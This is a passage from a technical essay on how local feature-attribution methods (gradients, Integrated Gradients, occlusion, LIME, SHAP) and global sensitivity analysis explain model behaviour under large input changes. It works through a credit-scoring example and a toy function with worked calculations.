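# Local and global explanations of how models respond to large input changes

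## The question and the function used to compare the methods

Explanation methods for machine-learning models relate a model's output to its inputs. Most are either local or global. Local methods take a single input, such as one loan application or one photograph, and score each part by its contribution to the output. Global methods measure how strongly each variable affects the output across a range of possible inputs. They come mostly from sensitivity analysis, which developed around computer simulations of systems such as river basins and nuclear plants. People use both kinds of method to judge how a model will behave when its inputs change. How useful either kind is when many inputs change greatly at once depends on how the methods work and on the exact question being asked.

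All of these methods treat a trained model as a fixed function f, which training produces from a dataset and some settings. The function takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn), called inputs or "features", and returns an output, such as a credit score or the score an image classifier gives to the label "rooster". A separate rule turns the output into a decision. If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, an applicant whose score falls from 780 to 640 is still approved, but one whose score falls from 604 to 598 is refused. Most explanation methods work on the output, so anyone who cares about decisions also has to consider the pass mark.

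### A loan model in a recession

A bank may use such a model to score applicants as the economy turns down, and a refused applicant will ask why. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons and adds that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders with scoring systems may choose these reasons in more than one way. They may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the largest shortfalls. They may also make the comparison with the average of everyone who applied.

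The choice of comparison group can change the leading reason given for the same refusal. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a refused applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If people who barely passed average 35 and 40, the applicant falls short of them by 15 points on income and 10 on payment history, so income is the leading reason. If all applicants together average 38 and 55, the shortfalls are 18 and 25, so payment history is the leading reason.

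The comparison group serves here as a *baseline*, the reference input or distribution of inputs against which one measures an explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace several well-known failures of local methods to choices of this sort and conclude that the results have meaning only relative to those choices. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) points out that explanation tools rely on static reference samples while borrowers and markets change, so a lender who reaches the same result for a person twice, six months apart, may give different reasons for it.

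The applicant might next ask how paying off another $100 of card debt would affect the score. This question is about a small change in one input while the others stay fixed, and the answer can be very different from the reasons for the refusal. If the model treats all incomes under $20,000 alike, a $500 raise would not change the score of someone earning $15,000, even though low income may be the main reason for the refusal.

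The bank's risk managers also worry about how the scores will change when many inputs move far together. The US central bank publishes an example for its yearly stress test of large banks. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment climbs 5.5 percentage points to 10%, while house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices 39% and share prices 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) stressed that the scenario is not a forecast. Its figures are national and are used in models of bank losses, not in decisions on single loans. For applicants, though, such changes would bring lost wages, shrinking home equity and growing card balances, often in the same household.

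This is a *realistic shift*, a large change of inputs that could occur in use and that keeps the dependencies between inputs plausible. A *one-at-a-time analysis* instead changes a single input and holds the others fixed. With the Federal Reserve's variables, it would set unemployment to 10% while leaving house prices unchanged.

Neither of the answers given to the applicant settles the bank's question. The reasons for the refusal apply to one person compared with one baseline. The effect of a hundred dollars of debt holds only near that person's current circumstances. It might be 2 points if the person has a job and 20 if they don't.

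All of this concerns the model, but a recession also changes the borrowers. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, use Fannie Mae mortgage data to trace how the 2008 crisis changed how risky particular groups of borrowers were, and fit a correction on top of a model that the crisis had made obsolete. A perfect explanation of the obsolete model would have shown how its scores responded to the new inputs, but probing the model alone cannot show whether those scores still matched the risk of default.

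### Global over what?

A *local explanation* accounts for the model's output at one input. The most common form is an *attribution*, which gives each feature a score for its share of the credit for that output. A *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. The distinction blurs when a local explanation depends on inputs far from the one it explains. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a new local method, raises this objection to a popular family of local attributions that simulate the absence of a feature by drawing replacement values from the entire dataset.

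The word "global" also invites a misreading. It suggests that a method covers everything the model could ever do. But a measure of average influence needs weights, and the weights come from the *input distribution*: the ranges, probabilities and dependencies that the analyst assigns to the inputs. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, work out what follows when the analyst cannot settle on one distribution. Their example is a traditional test case of the field, the Ishigami function,

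g = sin(x1)·(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2),

where a and b are constants. Let all three inputs be independent and uniform between −π and π. Since sin(x1) then averages to zero, x3 has no average effect of its own, and all its influence comes through its combination with x1. Now shrink the ranges to 0 to π. The average of sin(x1) becomes 2/π, and x3 acquires a separate effect, equal to (2b/π)·(x3⁴ − π⁴/5). The function is the same as before.

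The choice of input distribution also matters for models other than sine functions. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a review that found nineteen different distributions in use for climate sensitivity within ten years, and a study of a crop model in which uncertainty about the distribution changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases. A bank faces a similar choice between using last year's applicants and using the applicants it would see in a recession. If it ranks inputs using last year's applicants, the ranking is global only for that group.

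Some statements hold without any weighting. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes one from credit regulation, the requirement that raising any exposure input must never lower the risk score. This must hold exactly, for every input, rather than on average over a validation set. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if a function is monotone, the direction of an input's effect is the same under any distribution. They find no such guarantee for the ranking of inputs by importance, or for the strength of interactions. So a bank with a monotone model can be sure that its risk scores will not fall if every exposure rises, but it may still be wrong about which exposure will matter most.

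An *interaction* is an effect of several inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects. If losing a job lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, a fall in the value of their house lowers it by 10, and both together lower it by 90, the extra 40 points are an interaction. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, distinguishes this from correlation, which exists among the inputs regardless of how the model combines them, as when people lose jobs and home equity in the same years. Both can occur in a recession, and an analyst who allows for only one will misjudge the result. Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring correlation can bias or even falsify the results.

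### Two fields that grew up apart

Sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistics of experiments. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) begins in 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables with a non-linear relation, and continues through Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s. By the 1950s experimenters were varying several factors in one design to see their joint effects. Computers then let researchers experiment on a model instead of in a field or laboratory. In 1978 Holling and Walters, writing on environmental management, held that reliable results required varying the parameters simultaneously over a wide range. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the method now named after him, which splits the variance of a model's output into shares for single inputs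 and for combinations of them. According to *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)* (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026), the method addresses how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes.

Most modellers still did not adopt global methods. Tarantola and colleagues surveyed 16,513 documents on sensitivity analysis and found that global methods accounted for roughly a fifth of the literature. They were surprised that finance and economics were absent from that literature, since both fields are so concerned with risk.

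Explanation in machine learning started from a different problem, which was that nobody could tell why a classifier had given one case its label. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed using the local gradient of the class probability, which is how fast the probability changes with each input at that case. This was later called "sensitivity analysis". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) both use the term for scores based on the gradient at a single input, and both warn that such scores explain a variation in the output but not its value. For a photograph of a rooster, the scores mark the pixels to change to make the picture more or less rooster-like to the model. Readers from simulation, where specialists had argued for decades against analysis at a single point, could easily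 take the term to mean something much broader.

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, which they define broadly as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. They write the whole machine-learning process as a chain of functions. A tuning procedure turns data into settings, a learning procedure turns data and settings into a trained model, and an explanation procedure turns the model, some data and its own settings into an explanation. Each interpretation method measures how some output in the chain responds to some input, so it counts as sensitivity analysis. Because an explanation is also an output of the chain, it can be tested in the same way, for instance by changing the sample used to produce it and recording how much the explanation changes.

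Their historical evidence is that machine learning reinvented much that already existed. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding described how to break a function into a sum of simpler terms, and Sobol' built on this decomposition. A closely related idea reappeared in machine learning in 2001 as partial dependence. Tests that change a learning algorithm's settings step by step along a path closely resemble older one-at-a-time methods. Few ideas passed in the other direction either. Razavi and colleagues note that both fields independently adopted Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

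The argument that explanation methods are a form of sensitivity analysis is hard to fault, but largely because it defines sensitivity analysis as any study of inputs and outputs. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) places the same methods in statistics, treating explanations as statistics of high-dimensional functions, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. The claim of Scholbeck and colleagues has practical weight because they list habits that could transfer to machine learning. Sensitivity analysts state in advance whether they want to find the most important inputs or discard the unimportant ones, and choose a measure to suit. They often screen many inputs with little computation before using more model runs (single evaluations of the model, the usual unit of computational effort) for an exact analysis. In machine learning, by contrast, there is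 no agreed definition of a feature's true importance, and scores from different methods are often not comparable.

Scholbeck and colleagues also discuss what seems to me the most serious obstacle to the transfer.

An analyst can reasonably run a simulator of a physical process anywhere within its input ranges. A machine-learning model, however, has usually learned from features that depend on one another, so large regions of its input space contained little or no training data, and its outputs there don't reflect a real process. They are still the model's true outputs, which may be enough for someone debugging it. Scholbeck and colleagues accept this point to some extent, but question the value of explaining the model in those regions. For some methods, they suggest computing effects only where the training data are dense. This restriction could exclude the cases the bank is asking about,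 because a recession pushes applicants into combinations of circumstances that were rare in the training data.

Researchers in the two fields have recently begun to borrow deliberately from each other. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) builds a global analysis for engineers on individual conditional expectation curves, a machine-learning tool that shows how the output for one case changes as one feature varies. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad are extending a method from hydrology and the environmental sciences towards explainable AI.

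### The running function

Sensitivity analysts commonly try out their methods on small formulas, for a reason that Razavi and colleagues spell out: one can check whether a method gives correct results only where one knows the true answer. The Ishigami function is one such formula. A simpler one is enough to compare local and global methods on the same numbers:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 3·x2·x3,

with the three inputs independent of one another and each uniform on [−1, 1]. At (0, 0, 0), the middle of every range, f is 0. At (1, 1, 1), the top of every range, it is 1 + 3 = 4. The move from the first point to the second is a large joint change in miniature, and it raises the output by 4.

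The input x1 acts independently of the other two, so raising it by 0.5 always adds 0.5 to the output. The inputs x2 and x3 affect the output only through their product. When x3 is 1, raising x2 by 0.5 adds 1.5 to the output, but when x3 is −1, the same step subtracts 1.5. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) note in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that attributions are easy to read when features act independently and become less clear when a model multiplies features together.

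The formula leaves out much of what makes the loan model hard to explain. It has only three inputs, no flat stretches and no pass mark. Its inputs interact, but they are independent and therefore uncorrelated. Under the uniform distribution, points are as dense near (1, 1, 1) as near (0, 0, 0), whereas few applicants in an ordinary year resemble those in a severe recession.

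## What a gradient says about distant inputs

The *gradient* of a model's output is a list of derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For the running function f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, the gradient is

∇f = (1, 3·x3, 3·x2),

so it differs from place to place. At (0, 0, 0) it is (1, 0, 0), and at (1, 1, 1) it is (1, 3, 3). Someone who looked only at the first point would conclude that x2 and x3 have no effect.

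Gradients are popular largely because they take little compute. A *backward pass* gives the derivatives for all the inputs at once. Estimating them by nudging each input in turn and rerunning the model would take 10,001 runs for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, one for the original image and one for each pixel. The backward pass works because a neural network is a long sequence of simple operations, each with a known derivative. After an ordinary run, which stores the intermediate results, the computer works back from the output to the inputs and multiplies the derivatives together by the chain rule.

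The running example shows how this saves work. A run first computes p = x2·x3 and then f = x1 + 3p. Going backwards, f changes by 1 for each unit of x1 and by 3 for each unit of p, while p changes by x3 for each unit of x2 and by x2 for each unit of x3. Multiplying these rates gives 3·x3 for x2 and 3·x2 for x3. Both calculations use the same factor of 3, and in a large network the inputs share nearly all of the work in this way. The whole gradient therefore takes about as much computation as a few model runs, however many inputs there are.

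### How the error grows with the change

To predict what happens when the inputs move from x to x + δ, one multiplies each derivative by the change in its input and adds up the results. The first-order Taylor expansion sets this prediction beside what it misses:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + R(δ).

The remainder R(δ) depends on how the gradient changes between x and x + δ. For a smooth function it equals ½·δᵀHδ, where H, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives at some point between those two inputs. If the curvature between them never exceeds M, the remainder is at most ½·M·‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. Doubling the move therefore doubles the change the gradient predicts but can quadruple the error.

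In the running function the remainder is exactly 3·δ2·δ3, from any starting point. Suppose all three inputs rise together from (0, 0, 0) to (t, t, t):

| t | Predicted change | True change | Error as share of true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0103 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 75% |

In the reverse direction, the gradient overestimates the change instead of underestimating it. Extrapolating from the gradient at (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0) gives a fall in output of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, but the actual fall is only 4. Both gradients are accurate close to the points where they are computed.

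All of the error here comes from changing x2 and x3 together. If only one of the three inputs changes, the gradient's prediction is exact however large the change, so checking the gradient one input at a time would not reveal the error.

### Flat stretches and linear regions

The gradient can be 0 even when a large change to the input would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, even though moving x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. The loan model that treats all incomes under $20,000 alike has the same problem.

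Language models can also saturate through their attention mechanism, which gives each earlier position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that when several positions carry much the same information, gradients can vanish even for influential attention scores, because lowering one score moves its weight to the other positions in the group. Lowering all of these positions' scores together could still change the output a great deal.

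In a ReLU network, each unit is either on and passes its value along, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so the gradient predicts changes in the output exactly. The input space is therefore divided into *linear regions*, each with its own gradient.

These regions tend to be small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured how far 10,000 points lay from the nearest region boundary. For a network with n neurons, the distance was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, which for 200 neurons is 0.002 to 0.0075 in the units of the network's inputs. They also counted the regions along straight lines through input space and found about as many regions as neurons, both before and after training. This is far below the theoretical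 maximum, which grows exponentially. But a large input change can still cross many regions, and the starting gradient is guaranteed to be exact only in the region where the change starts.

The number of crossings does not determine how wrong the gradient will be, because when one unit switches, the gradient changes only by that unit's contribution, which may be tiny. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) partly connects the number of crossings to the size of the error, with a bound that relates the density of boundaries around the data to how much the network's output varies across the input space. The second derivatives are zero inside every region, so curvature at the starting point cannot be used to predict the boundaries ahead.

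### From gradients to attributions

A gradient is a list of rates, whereas an attribution divides credit for an output. The simplest way to get from one to the other is *gradient times input*, which multiplies each input's value by its derivative:

xi · ∂f/∂xi.

At (1, 1, 1) this gives (1, 3, 3), which adds up to 7 although the output is 4. The method takes its derivatives at x, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as the first-order Taylor term around the origin. It uses the gradient at x to estimate how much the output would fall if every input went to zero, so it has the same error as the return journey above. It also assigns zero to any input whose value is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

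Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different defect, which is that maps of image gradients look noisy. They moved a photograph along a short line to a version that looks identical to a person. The classifier gave the correct label all the way, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise ε added:

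(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εk).

"SmoothGrad: Removing Noise by Adding Noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of the input values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of an input. The evidence that the resulting sensitivity maps are better is visual, since nobody knows the true importance of each pixel.

Smoothing the gradient does not improve its prediction for distant inputs in the running function. The noise is as likely to push x2 and x3 up as down, so the average gradient at (0, 0, 0) is still (1, 0, 0), and the predicted change is still 1. A common variant averages the absolute values of the derivatives instead. With 20% noise it gives about (1, 0.96, 0.96), which shows that x2 and x3 matter nearby, but not in which direction. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, while the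 absolute average is not the gradient of any blurred model. Both methods average over inputs close to a single point, whereas global methods average over a whole input distribution.

*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does cover distance. It chooses a baseline x′, draws a straight line from there to the input x, and averages the gradient along the line. The score of input i is

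(xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take (0, 0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1, 1) as the input. At a fraction α of the way the gradient is (1, 3α, 3α). Its average over the line is (1, 1.5, 1.5), and since each input moves by 1, those are also the scores. They add up to 4, the true change.

The attributions always add up to the total change in the output, a property called *completeness*. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each input's derivative multiplied by the speed at which that input is moving. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these rates along the line gives the total change. This also gives the correct total in the saturated example. Between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance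 of 2 gives 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

### What the path covers and what it leaves out

The attributions add up to the right total for any baseline, but how that total is divided among the inputs can change completely. If the baseline for the running function is (−1, −1, −1), where the output is 2, Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0, 0). So x2 and x3 get no credit, although they got three quarters of it with the zero baseline. Their negative and positive contributions cancel because the product x2·x3 starts at 1, falls to 0 halfway and rises back to 1.

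The path also affects the scores. Suppose x2 goes from 0 to 1 first, then x3, then x1. While x2 moves, x3 is still 0 and the output does not change, so x3 gets all 3 points of the product. If x3 moves before x2, x2 gets them instead. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the function, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements, each of which only this method satisfies. These results make the choice less arbitrary for people who accept the requirements, but they add no information about inputs off the line.

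How much a line can leave out is easy to see by adding a term to the running function. Let

g = x1 + 3·x2·x3 + 10·(x2 − x3)².

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), x2 equals x3, so the new term and its derivatives are zero. Integrated Gradients therefore gives g the same scores as f. At (1, 1, −1), however, f is −2 and g is 38. An explanation that fully accounts for one large change can thus be useless for another from the same starting point.

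*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also describes cases in which the line stays where the model's output is nearly flat and misses the transition that matters, so the method gives too little credit to influential words. Sarpong and Commey add that a line from a baseline of zeros can begin far from any real data. For a 40-year-old loan applicant, the line would pass through a 4-year-old with a tenth of the applicant's salary and mortgage, and the model's behaviour there would count towards the explanation.

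Other attribution methods may not get away from the gradient as much as their variety suggests. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider every method that meets three common requirements. Scores must add up to the change from the baseline. An input that never affects the output must get zero. And the scores for a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. They prove that for any smooth model, and any point x0 chosen for the expansion, such a method gives

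∇f(x0) × (x − x′) + the method's attribution of the Taylor remainder,

with the multiplication done input by input. If x0 is the input itself and the baseline is zero, the first part is gradient times input.

The proof splits the model into a linear part and a remainder. The third requirement lets the method score them separately, and the first two allow only one set of scores for the linear part. Methods that meet these requirements can therefore differ only in how they divide the remainder.

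Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this as a sign that the requirements are too restrictive and push methods towards similar results. That holds when the remainder is small. In the running function, expanding at (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 3), and Integrated Gradients adds (0, −1.5, −1.5) for the remainder. Expanding at (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0) plus (0, 1.5, 1.5), so three of the four points come from the remainder. Their bound on the remainder's scores grows with the number of inputs and the model's maximum curvature. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but the curvature increases as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, which makes the bound very loose.

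### Measured errors in language models

Researchers have measured the Taylor error inside language models. To find out how much an internal component contributes to an answer, they run the model on two prompts that differ in, for example, a name. They then copy the component's value from one run into the other and record how the answer's score changes. This method, *activation patching*, needs a separate run for each component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its two values.

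Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with true effects on fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 20% when the model had to work out which of two names completes a sentence, and 53% when it had to recall a fact. The change to the prompt was cruder in the fact-recall task, which used a random word instead of another name, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. One component of GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate.

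Zhang and Wang then added the second-order term, ½·δᵀHδ, which takes about three times as long to compute as a backward pass. On the name task, this cut Llama's error from 20% to 8%, and to 3.5% when they divided the change into five steps and corrected each one. On the factual task, even five steps left an error of 49%. For the small model Pythia-410M, a single correction on the name task raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the second-order approximation as well. Five steps reduced it to 18%. Zhang and Wang corrected components one at a time, so their figures leave out the interactions between components that change together, which cause all the error in the running example.

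The errors are fairly regular. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. They cut the error in estimated average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79% by measuring some effects exactly on a few prompts. This regularity may not extend to every kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between gradient estimates and true effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Changes to directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their true effect was negative.

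A change of wording moves many internal values at once. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a Taylor expansion to study why language models respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. They tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and twelve templates for asking them. For two versions of a prompt, let h be the model's internal state after a given layer and Δh the difference between the two states. The gradient's estimate of the change in the log probability of the correct answer is then at most

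‖gradient‖ · ‖Δh‖.

In Llama3.2-3B the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the two versions grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of the gradient and the distance rose through the layers in all eleven models. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. Within each family of models, those with a higher average product also tended to be less consistent in whether they answered correctly. Typing errors usually moved the internal state more than changes of spacing, case or punctuation, and these moved it more than paraphrases. It is unclear whether synonyms or reordered words have the larger effect, since the main text reports that reordering does and the appendix reports the reverse.

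Liu and Chu call the product an upper bound on the change in log probability, but they derive it after dropping the remainder, so it bounds only the linear estimate and the true change can be larger. They drop the remainder because, they argue, prompts with the same meaning lie close together. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the distance grows to 70.

They also tested whether the distance causes the inconsistency by copying the internal state of one version into the run of the other. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49, or about a factor of twelve in probability. Copying the state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. This shows that the difference passes through the internal state, but the result would probably be much the same whether or not the linear approximation was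 accurate.

The paper's final analysis varied templates and questions together, without using gradients, and calculated how much of the variance in the next word's score came from each. The template accounted for considerably more than the question in every model except two versions of GPT-2. This is a small global analysis, and its results depend on the choice of templates and questions instead of on a single starting prompt.

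## Removing or replacing parts of one input

Gradients describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Another family of methods makes large changes by removing part of the input, rerunning the model and recording how far the output moves. These methods need no derivatives, so they also work on decision trees and on commercial models that return only a score. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so in practice these methods replace the removed part with something else, which acts as the baseline.

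### Occlusion

The simplest version replaces one part at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, for each position, the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label was still "pomeranian" for most positions, but when the square hid the face and left a ball in view, it became "tennis ball". This method is called *occlusion*, and the score of a part is

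f(x) − f(x with that part replaced).

The running function f = x1 + 3·x2·x3 outputs 4 at (1, 1, 1). Replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output to 3, and replacing either x2 or x3 with 0 lowers it to 1. The occlusion scores are therefore (1, 3, 3). They add up to 7, although replacing all three inputs lowers the output by only 4. The product x2·x3 is zero when either factor is zero, so occlusion counts the same drop of 3 for both x2 and x3.

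Gradient times input gave the same scores, but only because this function is linear in each input separately. In the saturated example, replacing x = 2 with 0 shows the full change of 1, which the gradient does not capture.

Occlusion can also give too little credit. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that hiding only an eye or only the mouth may barely affect a classifier's score for a face, while hiding both may affect it a lot. The same happens with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. At (1, 1), replacing either input with 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each input a score of zero, yet replacing both lowers the output to 0. Occlusion misses these interactions because it changes one part at a time, and making the changes larger does not help.

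### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A *mask* z is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts stay. LIME draws many random masks, deletes the words or greys out the patches marked 0, and runs the model on each result. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs,

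g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + … + wd·zd,

choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · [f(x with mask z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).

D is the distance between the masked input and the original, and σ is a width the analyst sets. The coefficients w1 to wd are the scores, and LIME usually keeps only a few so that people can read the result.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This is useful to know before using the classifier on other text, although the explanation doesn't show what that text will look like.

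LIME's scores for the running function depend strongly on the width σ. If LIME uses each of the eight possible masks once, replaces removed inputs with 0, and sets D² to the number of inputs removed, the scores are (1, 3p, 3p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). As σ shrinks, p approaches 1 and the scores approach occlusion's (1, 3, 3). As σ grows, p approaches ½ and the scores approach (1, 1.5, 1.5). A width of 1 gives about (1, 2.2, 2.2).

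Even the narrow setting involves large changes, because D here measures how many inputs LIME removes, not how far each one moves. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, similarly object that on tabular data LIME's weights favour inputs that keep more of the original features, which need not be the inputs closest to the original. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose predictions no selection of patches could explain.

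### Shapley values and SHAP

*Shapley values* treat the features as players who share a payoff. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in output when it switches. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

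In the running function with a zero baseline, x1 adds 1 whenever it switches. The input x2 adds 3 in the half of the orders where x3 has already switched, and nothing in the other half. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 1.5, 1.5), which add up to 4. Occlusion counts only the case in which a feature switches last, so its partner is always present.

Integrated Gradients gave the same three scores as Shapley values, but it used the gradient along the diagonal of a cube, while Shapley values use the outputs at the cube's corners. The function g = f + 10·(x2 − x3)² matches f on that diagonal but not at every corner, yet its Shapley values are also (1, 1.5, 1.5). Switching x2 before x3 adds 10 to the output, and switching it after x3 subtracts 7, which averages to 1.5. Occlusion gives (1, −7, −7) for g. Averaging can therefore hide a large interaction even when the calculation has run the model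 on the inputs that reveal it.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the output being explained. An absent feature must get a score of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or rises whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

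An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and their number doubles with each extra feature. Lundberg and Lee's *KernelSHAP* instead estimates the scores with a regression like LIME's, but with the weights

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

where k is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a mask that keeps or removes just one gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The weights are infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the original input. LIME has no such constraint. With its widest setting it finds the coefficients (1, 1.5, 1.5) in the running example, but its formula predicts 3.25 at (1, 1, 1) instead of 4.

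The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features, but often approximate it by drawing the absent features from background data as if they were independent of the known ones. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show the difference between the two with a toy model that recommends every man and no woman for a job at a moving company. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The average recommendation is 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1.

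Lundberg and Lee's definition gives the man's sex and his lifting ability 0.05 each, even though the model ignores lifting, because everyone in these data who lifts well is a man. Drawing the absent features independently gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. Drawing them from a uniform distribution over all combinations gives sex 0.50. Independent draws avoid crediting a feature that the model never uses, but they can create combinations that do not occur in reality.

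### The baseline and the size of the change

The next table returns to (1, 1, 1) and replaces inputs with values increasingly far from 1, using the same replacement for all three.

| Replacement | Change if all are replaced | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.285, 0.285) |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.125, 1.125) |
| 0 | 4 | (1, 3, 3) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) |
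| −1 | 2 | (2, 6, 6) | (2, 0, 0) |

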